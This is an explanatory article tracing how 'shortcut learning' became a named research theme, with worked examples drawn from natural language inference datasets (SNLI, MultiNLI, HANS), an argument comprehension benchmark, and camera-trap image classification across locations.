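# How "shortcut learning" became a named research theme, 2018 to 2020

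## What a test score shows, and the names in use before 2018

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model does well on the usual test for a task by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, and fails when the cue no longer accompanies it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. It sorted new pictures of the same kind very well, but it had learned where in the picture each shape usually appeared. When position no longer indicated shape, its answers were no better than random guesses.

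Between 2018 and 2020, researchers in language processing, wildlife monitoring, medical imaging and computer vision reported failures that looked much like this one. An article by Geirhos and colleagues proposed one name for all of them, "shortcut learning". The article was a "perspective" (a survey that argues for a point of view), released as a preprint in April 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that November.

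### Training, testing and scores

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of answers. The correct answer for an input is its label. A feature is any property of the input that a rule for choosing the answer could use, such as the outline of an animal, the colour of the sky, or the word "not" in a sentence. Programmers collect a training set of labelled examples, but an optimisation procedure produces the rule, by adjusting the classifier until its answers match the labels.

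A model can match its training labels just by memorizing them, as a lookup table would, so researchers hold some examples back. They split the data at random, train the model on one part and score it on the other. Because the split is random, both parts follow the same probability distribution. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", so this kind of test is called an i.i.d. test. It detects overfitting, where a model gets its training examples right but gets new examples of the same sort wrong. A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed test and score that research groups use to compare their models. The most popular benchmarks of 2020 still relied on i.i.d. tests. An out-of-distribution test, or o.o.d. test, uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training scans.

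A high i.i.d. score means that the model is right on most inputs drawn from the test distribution. It doesn't show whether the model is right on inputs that hardly ever occur in that distribution.

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest score. Medical papers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. A diagnostic model usually returns a number for each patient, and numbers above a chosen threshold count as positive findings. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. For example, if three patients with pneumonia get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it get 0.5 and 0.2, the model correctly ranks five of the six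 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random numbers would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like accuracy, AUC depends only on the model's outputs, so it doesn't show what in the scan produced them.

An agent is a system that, unlike a classifier, takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated room. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it observes. The designers score its behaviour with a number called the reward, and training changes the policy to raise that number.

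### Two rules with one score

A made-up example with four photographs shows the limit of an i.i.d. test. A model is meant to tell cats from dogs, but all the cat owners took their pictures indoors and all the dog owners took theirs outdoors.

| Photograph | Animal's shape | Setting | Label | Answer by shape | Answer by setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | indoors | cat | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | indoors | cat | cat | cat |
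| 3 | dog | outdoors | dog | dog | dog |
| 4 | dog | outdoors | dog | dog | dog |

Both rules get four out of four. They would also get perfect scores on an i.i.d. test of a million pictures, because every picture from the same source shows an indoor cat or an outdoor dog. Only a picture like a cat on a lawn or a dog on a sofa can separate them, because the shape rule labels it correctly and the setting rule doesn't.

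Four rules fit the table. Besides the shape rule and the setting rule, one could answer "cat" only when the animal is cat-shaped and indoors, or answer "cat" when either of these holds. Two features with two values each make four kinds of picture. The training set determines the answer for two kinds and leaves the other two open, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules have identical i.i.d. scores. On a test with all four kinds in equal numbers, the shape rule would score 100 per cent, the setting rule 50, and the two mixed rules 75 each. The number of such rules grows very quickly as features are added. Ten perfectly correlated two-valued features make 1,024 kinds of picture, the training set determines the answer for only two, and 2 to the power of 1,022 rules fit.

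The four rows don't make shape the right choice, either. If the same person had wanted to sort indoor from outdoor photographs, they could have used the same pictures, and a model that relied on the animal's shape would have been the faulty one. People often have a firm idea of the intended solution, the rule that the designers want, but Geirhos and colleagues admit that it is "in the eye of the beholder".

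Even though real correlations are seldom perfect, an i.i.d. test can fail to distinguish the setting rule from a shape rule. If 5 per cent of the pictures break the pattern, the setting rule scores 95 per cent and a flawless shape rule scores 100. But a network that has to learn to detect shapes from examples will make mistakes, and if it errs on 5 per cent of pictures, it also scores 95 per cent.

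Statisticians have an older term for part of this, "spurious correlation", which means an association between two things when neither causes the other. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks and births. The number of storks correlates with the human birth rate, so a good predictor of the birth rate may well use it as an input. That predictor works well on i.i.d. data, but it is useless to a government that wants to know whether breeding more storks would raise the birth rate, because breeding storks is an intervention and the i.i.d. assumption does not cover interventions.

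Machine learning authors have come to use the term more loosely, often for any association they would rather a model did not exploit, and some of those associations are causal. For example, doctors insert a chest drain because a patient has a collapsed lung, so the drain on the X-ray is an effect of the disease. But a model that relies on drains would not help patients who have not yet been treated.

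### Five older names

Geirhos and colleagues listed five existing terms for the problem: covariate shift, where the inputs change between training and use; anti-causal learning, where a model infers a cause from its effect; dataset bias, where the way data is collected affects what it contains; the tank legend, about a network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks; and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that watched its questioner for cues.

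The earliest example is the horse Hans, which Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, showed around Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 a commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the person and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he needed a questioner who knew the answer. Without noticing it, the questioner grew tense as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Pfungst had in effect run an o.o.d. test by separating the correct answer from the questioner's signal, which had coincided in every public performance, as shape and setting do in the table.

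The tank story has the same plot as the horse story, with a neural network in place of the horse. In its fuller versions, researchers take 200 photographs of woodland, half of them with camouflaged tanks, and train a network on 100 of the pictures. It classifies the other 100 without a mistake. The Pentagon then tries it on its own photographs and gets results no better than chance, and someone notices that all the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay since much extended, Branwen (2011) collected printed versions dating back to 1992 and found that they disagree about nearly everything, including the decade, the army and whether the clue was cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. None can be traced to a report of the experiment. The most likely source is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting at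 a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

Branwen also noticed that people who tell the story confuse two faults. In some versions, the network fails on photographs held back from the original batch, which would be overfitting. In others, it passes that test but fails on somebody else's photographs, and only these versions describe what Geirhos and colleagues mean by a shortcut.

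Torralba and Efros (2011) measured dataset bias in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to guess which collection an image came from. The best version was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing, and was still improving as they added training images. Some of this accuracy comes from harmless differences in subject, such as city streets in one collection and countryside in another. But with cropped pictures of cars alone, from five collections, the classifier still reached 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

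That experiment shows that each collection has a recognisable signature. Whether object classifiers suffer from it is a separate matter, which Torralba and Efros tested by training on one collection and testing on another. For pictures with and without cars, the average score (average precision, which is high when the true cars come at the top of the ranking) was 53.4 per cent when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. The spread around these averages is wide:

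| Training collection | Score on itself | Mean score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |

The drop partly reflects how hard each test is. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on the other collections, almost certainly because the other tests were easier. The car tests had 50 cars among 1,050 pictures, so a random ordering would score about 5. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 7.5 on SUN09, a collection of everyday scenes. Branwen is somewhat reassured that no pair of collections brought the score down to nearly zero, but scores should be compared with 5 instead.

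Covariate shift is the most exact of the five terms. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, define it as the case where the distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. It can occur, for example, when a spam filter trained on public collections of e-mail is used on a private inbox. Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a remedy in 2000 for cases where both input distributions are known, which is to weight the loss on each training example by the ratio of the input's probability in use to its probability in training.

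expected loss in use = expected value, over the training distribution, of [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × loss

If 5 per cent of the training pictures in the cats and dogs example break the pattern and half of the pictures in use do, an outdoor cat gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and an indoor cat gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. Under these weights, the setting rule's accuracy on the training data falls from 95 per cent to 50, which is what it would be in use. A few exceptions are therefore enough to expose the rule, provided that someone knows how the pictures in use will differ. With no exceptions, the method fails because the weight for an outdoor cat would have a zero in the denominator. Bickel and colleagues state that the training distribution has to cover every input that can turn up later, a condition that the four-row table violates.

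According to Schölkopf and colleagues, whether it is safe to assume that p(y|x) stays the same depends on whether the input causes the output or the output causes the input. A cell's machinery splices a gene's transcript according to its sequence, and there is no reason for the machinery to change because a biologist feeds in sequences from another species. The input causes the output here, so the assumption is reasonable. In handwriting recognition, the output causes the input, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the model has to infer the intention from the image. Suppose an ambiguous stroke turns up in 10 per cent of intended sevens and 5 per cent of intended ones. Where the two digits are equally common, the stroke is twice as likely to be a seven as a one. Where ones are four times as common, Bayes' rule gives 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 for seven and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04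 for one, so the best answer is now one, though nobody's handwriting has changed. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled that he had hoped to make classifiers robust by building causality into them, and then noticed how many of them were predicting causes from effects.

These five terms mean different things. Covariate shift describes a pair of distributions, and it can occur without any misleading cue. Torralba and Efros count disagreements about labels among the sources of dataset bias, as when one annotator writes "grass" and another writes "lawn", but such a disagreement is not a shortcut. Hans had a person in front of him who gave away the answer. Geirhos and colleagues nonetheless put all of this under one heading, together with the new findings from language, wildlife, medicine and vision. Why did that happen in 2020, when Torralba and Efros had published their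 figures nine years earlier and Pfungst his more than a century earlier? And would one explanation or one remedy serve for all of the findings, or do they only look alike?

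## Annotation artifacts in language datasets

Much of the evidence from language processing comes from one task, natural language inference. A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". The right answer depends on both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which is right a third of the time when the three labels are equally common. In 2018, several research groups independently found that a simple program could get two thirds of the answers right on one of the main datasets from the hypothesis alone.

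### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

Earlier hand-labelled datasets for natural language inference were generally too small for training modern neural networks. Those from the main competition series, Recognizing Textual Entailment, had fewer than a thousand examples each, and SICK, a larger dataset from 2014, had 4,500 for training. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues therefore hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets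 are sitting on a couch".

The original captions became the premises and the workers' sentences became the hypotheses. The dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 570,152 pairs. The three labels occur in nearly equal numbers because every worker had to write one sentence of each kind.

Bowman and colleagues also had four other workers label about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI. At least three of the five people agreed on 98 per cent of these, and the majority's label matched the original worker's label 91 per cent of the time, so the labels are mostly right. Any problem with SNLI would be in the choice of sentences as a whole, and checking pairs one at a time would not reveal it.

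*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method from captions to ten genres of written and spoken English. Its dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs and two test sets. The "matched" set comes from the five genres that also supplied training data, and the "mismatched" set comes from genres that supplied none (*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, 2017). The mismatched set is therefore an out-of-distribution test of topic and style, but not of how people write hypotheses, because crowd workers wrote those in the same way for every genre.

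### Guessing the label from half the input

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. The table compares its accuracy with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label.

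| Test set | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The patterns behind these scores come from the way annotators write, so Gururangan and colleagues called them annotation artifacts. A model that gets only part of the input, like this one, is called a partial-input baseline. Its score was less than two points lower on mismatched genres than on matched ones, so most of the patterns have little to do with the subject matter.

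The telltale words suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably substituted for "dog", "guitar" and "beach". Neutral ones add details that the caption leaves open, using words like "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "never", as well as "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" is also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The researchers may have encouraged some of these habits themselves, since the model answer in their instructions uses "animals" and "outdoors" in its true caption and the purpose clause "to catch a stick" in its neutral one.

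The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words or punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

Next, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Examples that fastText had classified correctly were "easy" and the rest were "hard". They then trained three leading models on complete pairs and scored them on both parts of SNLI:

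| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model (DAM) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN) | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" concluded that most of the models' success comes from the easy examples. But the easy examples make up two thirds of the test set, so the same would be true of a model that was equally accurate on easy and hard examples. The gap of 21 to 23 points between easy and hard accuracy is better evidence, although it could also arise because some hard pairs are difficult or have doubtful labels. The models still got around 70 per cent of the hard pairs right. These are the pairs that fastText got wrong when given only the hypothesis, so the models must be using the premise or patterns in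 the hypothesis that fastText missed.

Deleting the easy examples would still leave artifacts in the dataset. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would occur only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it would signal that the label wasn't contradiction. Some easy examples also teach things a model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance the patterns across the labels. They also warned that models will "exploit shortcuts in the data", two years before Geirhos and colleagues made "shortcut" a general term.

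SNLI and MultiNLI were built by the same method, which may have caused the artifacts. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two of the datasets and only judged existing pairs for five. For the other three, a program converted data from another language task.

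| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd writing | 550,000 | 34.3 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | crowd writing | 425,000 | 35.5 | 55.5 |
| SPR | conversion | 150,000 | 65.4 | 86.6 |
| FN+ | conversion | 150,000 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| JOCI | crowd judgement | 30,000 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| SciTail | crowd judgement | 25,000 | 60.0 | 66.6 |
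| SICK | crowd judgement | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | crowd judgement | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | crowd judgement | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | conversion | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. The largest gains relative to the baseline were on the two datasets that crowd workers wrote, but crowd writing can't be the whole explanation, because the network also gained 21 points on SPR, which a program produced. Its score on SPR also beat the best published result for models given both sentences, which was 80.6.

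The reasons differ from one dataset to another. In FN+, a program made many of the non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with a bad substitute, producing sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand and found that the network tended to label ungrammatical ones as not entailed. This is clearly an artifact, but SPR is a less clear case. Its hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can tell without reading a premise that the first is true and the second false. A network that gets these right has learned a fact about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues took this as a sign that such pairs don't test inference, not as an error.

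### How much one word gives away

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a label by its conditional probability:

p(label | word) = (occurrences of the word with that label) / (all occurrences of the word)

In one set of SNLI counts, "no" occurs 31 times in hypotheses, and 26 of those (0.84) are labeled contradiction. If the word were unrelated to the label, about a third of the 31, or 10.3, would be contradictions, with a standard deviation of √(31 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 2.6. The actual count is 15.7 higher, or six standard deviations, which is far too much to be chance. The odds of contradiction are 1 to 2 for a random hypothesis and 26 to 5 for one containing "no", about ten times higher.

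The number of standard deviations is the z-statistic. In the form that *No More Distractions* (2024) uses for SNLI, it is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the observed probability of the label given the word, p₀ is the probability expected by chance (here 1/3) and n is the number of times the word occurs. For "no", this gives 0.505/0.085, or about 6. It matters because probabilities alone are misleading for rare words. "Opposing" has a perfect score of 1.00 for entailment, but it occurs only five times, and five out of five happens by chance once in 243 tries. SNLI contains 37,026 distinct words, so a few rare ones will have perfect records by accident. "Nobody" also scores 1.00, for contradiction, but on 52 occurrences, and its z is about 10. *Competency Problems* (2021) applied the test to every word in SNLI and found many more skewed words than a ranking by probability would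 suggest.

Even a very reliable word doesn't help much if it is rare. Proebsting and Poliak's *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports 592 occurrences of "Nobody" in a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, 93 per cent of them in contradictions. Someone who guessed at random, but answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared, would gain 592 × (0.93 − 0.33), or roughly 350 correct answers, which is about a quarter of a percentage point. The 67 per cent that fastText reached must therefore come from many cues combined.

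### From a pattern in the data to a rule in the model

These results show that a model could do well by using artifacts, but not that a model trained on complete pairs does so. The hypothesis-only classifier could use only artifacts, while a full model can also use the premise. To find out which rule a full model follows, researchers have to test it on pairs where the suspected rule and the intended solution give different answers, as with the dog on the sofa in the cats and dogs example.

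*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models rely on word overlap, answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer, wrongly, when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper also tested two narrower versions of the rule. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is followed by "The actor danced". In the other, it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is followed by "The artist slept".

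Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 pairs that they generated from templates, 10,000 for each version of the rule. Each version is right on half of its pairs and wrong on the other half. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MultiNLI training set, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

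They trained four models on MultiNLI. DA (called DAM above) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN uses a parse tree. The fourth, BERT, is a large network that Google had first trained on a huge amount of general text. It was among the best models at this task at the time. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guesses would score 50 per cent in each of the last four columns.

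| Model | MultiNLI test set | Any overlap, rule right | Any overlap, rule wrong | Unbroken stretch, rule wrong | Grammatical unit, rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A model that was confused by the odd sentences would have scored about 50 per cent. Scores near zero mean that the models consistently gave the wrong answer that the overlap rule predicts. Crowd workers found the HANS sentences hard and got only 76 per cent right, but they did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 per cent) or non-entailment (77 per cent). Three linguists averaged 97 per cent.

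The ordinary test could not reveal that a model relied on the overlap rule, because too few examples contradict it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the MultiNLI training set that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, out of 392,702. If a test set has the same mix, a model that gets every contradicting pair wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with an extra rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

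BERT scored 0 per cent on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object of a sentence, although other research had found that it could tell the two apart. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8 per cent of its size, BERT's scores on HANS rose to 100 per cent and its MultiNLI score barely changed (84.4 per cent, compared with 84.1). The training data therefore explained most of the failure on HANS, but not all of it, because SPINN had done better than DA and ESIM on some of the pairs with the same training.

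BERT's improvement from the extra training generalized only partly. In one experiment, the researchers left some types of sentence out of the extra training pairs. BERT then got 0 per cent of the entailed passive sentences right, probably because all the passives remaining in those pairs were non-entailed and it had learned a new rule that passives are never entailed. On another group's test set of comparisons (such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog), the extra training raised BERT's score on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

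### An argument task without the argument

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a suspiciously high score by BERT on an argument comprehension task. The model is given a claim and a reason, and has to choose which of two further statements, called warrants, connects them. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. Answering requires some knowledge of monopolies and web searches, and the training set had only 1,210 examples. BERT still reached 77 per cent accuracy in its best run, compared with 80 per cent for people without training in the task.

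Niven and Kao looked for words that occur in only one warrant of a pair. They defined a word's coverage as the share of examples where this happens, and its productivity as the share of those examples in which the warrant containing it is correct. The word "not", the strongest of many such cues, had 64 per cent coverage and 61 per cent productivity over the whole dataset. Its productivity in the test set was only 52 per cent, barely above chance, so it can't explain BERT's score by itself.

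Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, and it reached 71 per cent at best. Adding the reasons raised the best score to 75, and adding the claims instead raised it to 73. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71 to account for the entire 77. This sum is unconvincing because each figure is the best of 20 runs. The median score falls from 67.5 to 57.4 when the reasons are added, and to 50.3 when the claims are added instead.

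Their other experiment is much stronger. For every test example, they added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant becomes that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that ignores the claim and picks the same warrant both times is right exactly once in each pair, so cues in the warrants alone cannot raise its accuracy above 50 per cent. BERT, trained on the original data, fell to a median accuracy of 50.5 per cent and a maximum of 53.3 per cent.

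Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems fair for the models they trained on the original data. They also reported that models trained on mirrored data scored above chance on the mirrored test. They attributed this to more cues in the combinations of claims and warrants, and promised details in a later paper.

The team that created the task had nearly found the problem two years earlier. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) describes adding the same kind of mirror image to the training set, after which the neural models did no better than random guessing. The team took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task by looking at words and phrases. If Niven and Kao are right, the models had been relying on words and phrases, and the mirror images made those cues useless.

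### When a partial-input baseline finds nothing

By 2019, many dataset builders were running partial-input baselines, and not only for inference. In visual question answering, for example, a model can answer many of the questions without the image. A high score is a warning, but builders also began to treat a low score as a clean bill of health. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why it isn't. Each premise is one of the letters A, C and E, each hypothesis is one of the letters B, D and F, and the combination determines the label:

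| | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Suppose a dataset pairs each of three premises with each of three hypotheses, so that every premise and every hypothesis appears once with each of three labels. A model that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis can't do better than one in three, but a model that sees both can memorize the nine combinations and label every pair correctly without understanding language.

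They found a milder case of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3 per cent with both sentences and 70.1 with the hypothesis alone. With the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6, solving 15 per cent of the examples that had been "hard". In one of these, the premise has a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis says he is crying. The model predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted "contradiction" when the word "camera" was added. The most similar training examples were other captions of children smiling at cameras. The guess is reasonable because people tend to smile at cameras, but the word "camera" doesn't contradict crying.

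The results for the four datasets where Poliak and colleagues found no gain call for similar caution. These are the four smallest datasets, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too little to learn from. In SICK, one of the four, the hypotheses do carry information about their labels. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and tested it on SICK, where its average AUC was 0.625, compared with 0.5 for random answers. Poliak and colleagues could have missed this because the training set was small, or because accuracy doesn't reflect a weak signal when one label is much more common than the others.

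The same cues were useless or harmful on other datasets. On JOCI, the SNLI-trained model had an AUC of 0.508, and a model trained on MultiNLI hypotheses had 0.459, which is worse than random. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the cues by weighting each training pair by 1/p(label | hypothesis), which resembles the remedy for covariate shift. If the whole hypothesis were the word "Nobody", a contradiction would get a weight of 1/0.93, or about 1.1. If the remaining 7 per cent were split evenly between the other labels, an entailment would get 1/0.035, or about 29. Small errors in such low probabilities change the weights greatly, so Zhang and colleagues had to apply smoothing.

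With the lightest correction, a full model trained on MultiNLI improved from 41.2 to 48.8 per cent on JOCI and from 56.7 to 58.4 per cent on SICK. On MultiNLI's own matched set it dropped from 76.2 to 71.5 per cent, so anyone judging the method only by this i.i.d. test would have rejected it.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Dataset builders have since started using language models instead of crowd workers because the models are cheaper and faster. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, including the example about dogs in a field, and had them write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72 per cent on the human-written hypotheses, 86 on Mistral's, 91 on Llama's and 96 on GPT-4's.

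The models' hypotheses resembled the workers' but were less varied. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. If the three labels are equally common, "swimming" appears in about a third of GPT-4's contradictions. In SNLI, the most common giveaway word for contradiction, "sleeping", appears in only about 3 per cent of contradictions. The sample answer also influenced GPT-4's wording, as "outdoors" occurs 8,182 times in its hypotheses, and 97 per cent of those uses are in entailed hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88 per cent) than on other human ones (72 per cent).

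Bad labelling doesn't explain these scores. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7 per cent of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77 per cent of its labels. GPT-4's dataset had the highest agreement of all, but it was also the easiest to solve without the premise.

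## Camera location and hospital as unintended cues

The cues in SNLI came from the people who wrote its sentences. Photographs and X-rays carry traces of where they were taken, and these can help a classifier guess the right answer, because bobcats are more common in some canyons than others and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals. In 2018, two research groups tested how well image classifiers work on images from places that supplied none of their training data.

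### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one spot in the wild, where heat or motion triggers it. Its background hardly changes from one picture to the next. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations. Each image was labelled with one of 15 kinds of animal or as empty. They trained classifiers on images from ten locations, then tested them on new images from those ten and from nine others. They used images from the twentieth location to help decide when to stop training.

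At the familiar locations, the training pictures came from even days and the test pictures from odd days. With a single cut-off date, the vegetation and animals could have changed with the seasons between training and testing. All 20 cameras were in the same region, so the new locations had much the same wildlife as the familiar ones. The test at familiar locations is therefore close to an i.i.d. test, while the test at new locations is an o.o.d. test in which mainly the place changes.

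A random split of the images would have hidden the problem. These cameras take up to five frames about a second apart, so the test set would have contained near-copies of the training pictures. Keeping each burst together prevents that, but the background is still a cue because every location has its own mix of species. A network that recognised the backgrounds and ignored the animals could still do well on new pictures from the same cameras, and its score would fall only on pictures from other cameras. Another group had already reported 94.9 per cent accuracy on Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection of camera-trap pictures from Africa, but Beery and colleagues pointed out that none of the earlier studies they reviewed included results for unseen locations.

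The table gives the classifier's error rates, in percent, on images that contain an animal. Two rows use one prediction per burst, taken from the frame with the highest confidence.

| Input to the classifier | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Whole image, one answer per burst | 17.7 | 34.5 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Cropped to the animal, one answer per burst | 7.1 | 15.8 |

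The error rate at new locations is roughly double the rate at familiar ones, or more. The two test sets have a similar overall mix of species, so a change in the mix probably doesn't explain the increase. More pictures from the same cameras barely helped. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new locations was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Beery and colleagues estimated that a classifier needs 10,000 examples of a species to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at familiar ones. That estimate is rough because the lines it comes from fit the data loosely (the average r² was 0.26).

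It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the background. Cropping removes most of the background and cuts the gap between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the network had been using it. But with cropped images, the error rate at new locations is 2.4 times the rate at familiar ones, compared with 2.2 times for whole images. Cropped images still show some background, and the cameras also differ in viewing angle and lighting, with some using infrared and others a white flash. Some of the mistakes look ordinary, such as calling a bobcat a cat. To find out which rule the network had learned, someone would have to show it the same animal against different backgrounds, much as McCoy and colleagues built sentence pairs that broke the overlap rule.

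Beery and colleagues also tested detectors, which only have to draw a box around an animal without naming it. On single frames, one detector's mean average precision (higher is better) was 77.1 at familiar locations and 70.2 at new ones. The gap almost disappeared when they used the most confident frame of each burst, with scores of 84.8 and 84.1. This fits the idea that the classifiers relied on the location, since a background is much more useful for guessing the species than for finding the animal in the frame.

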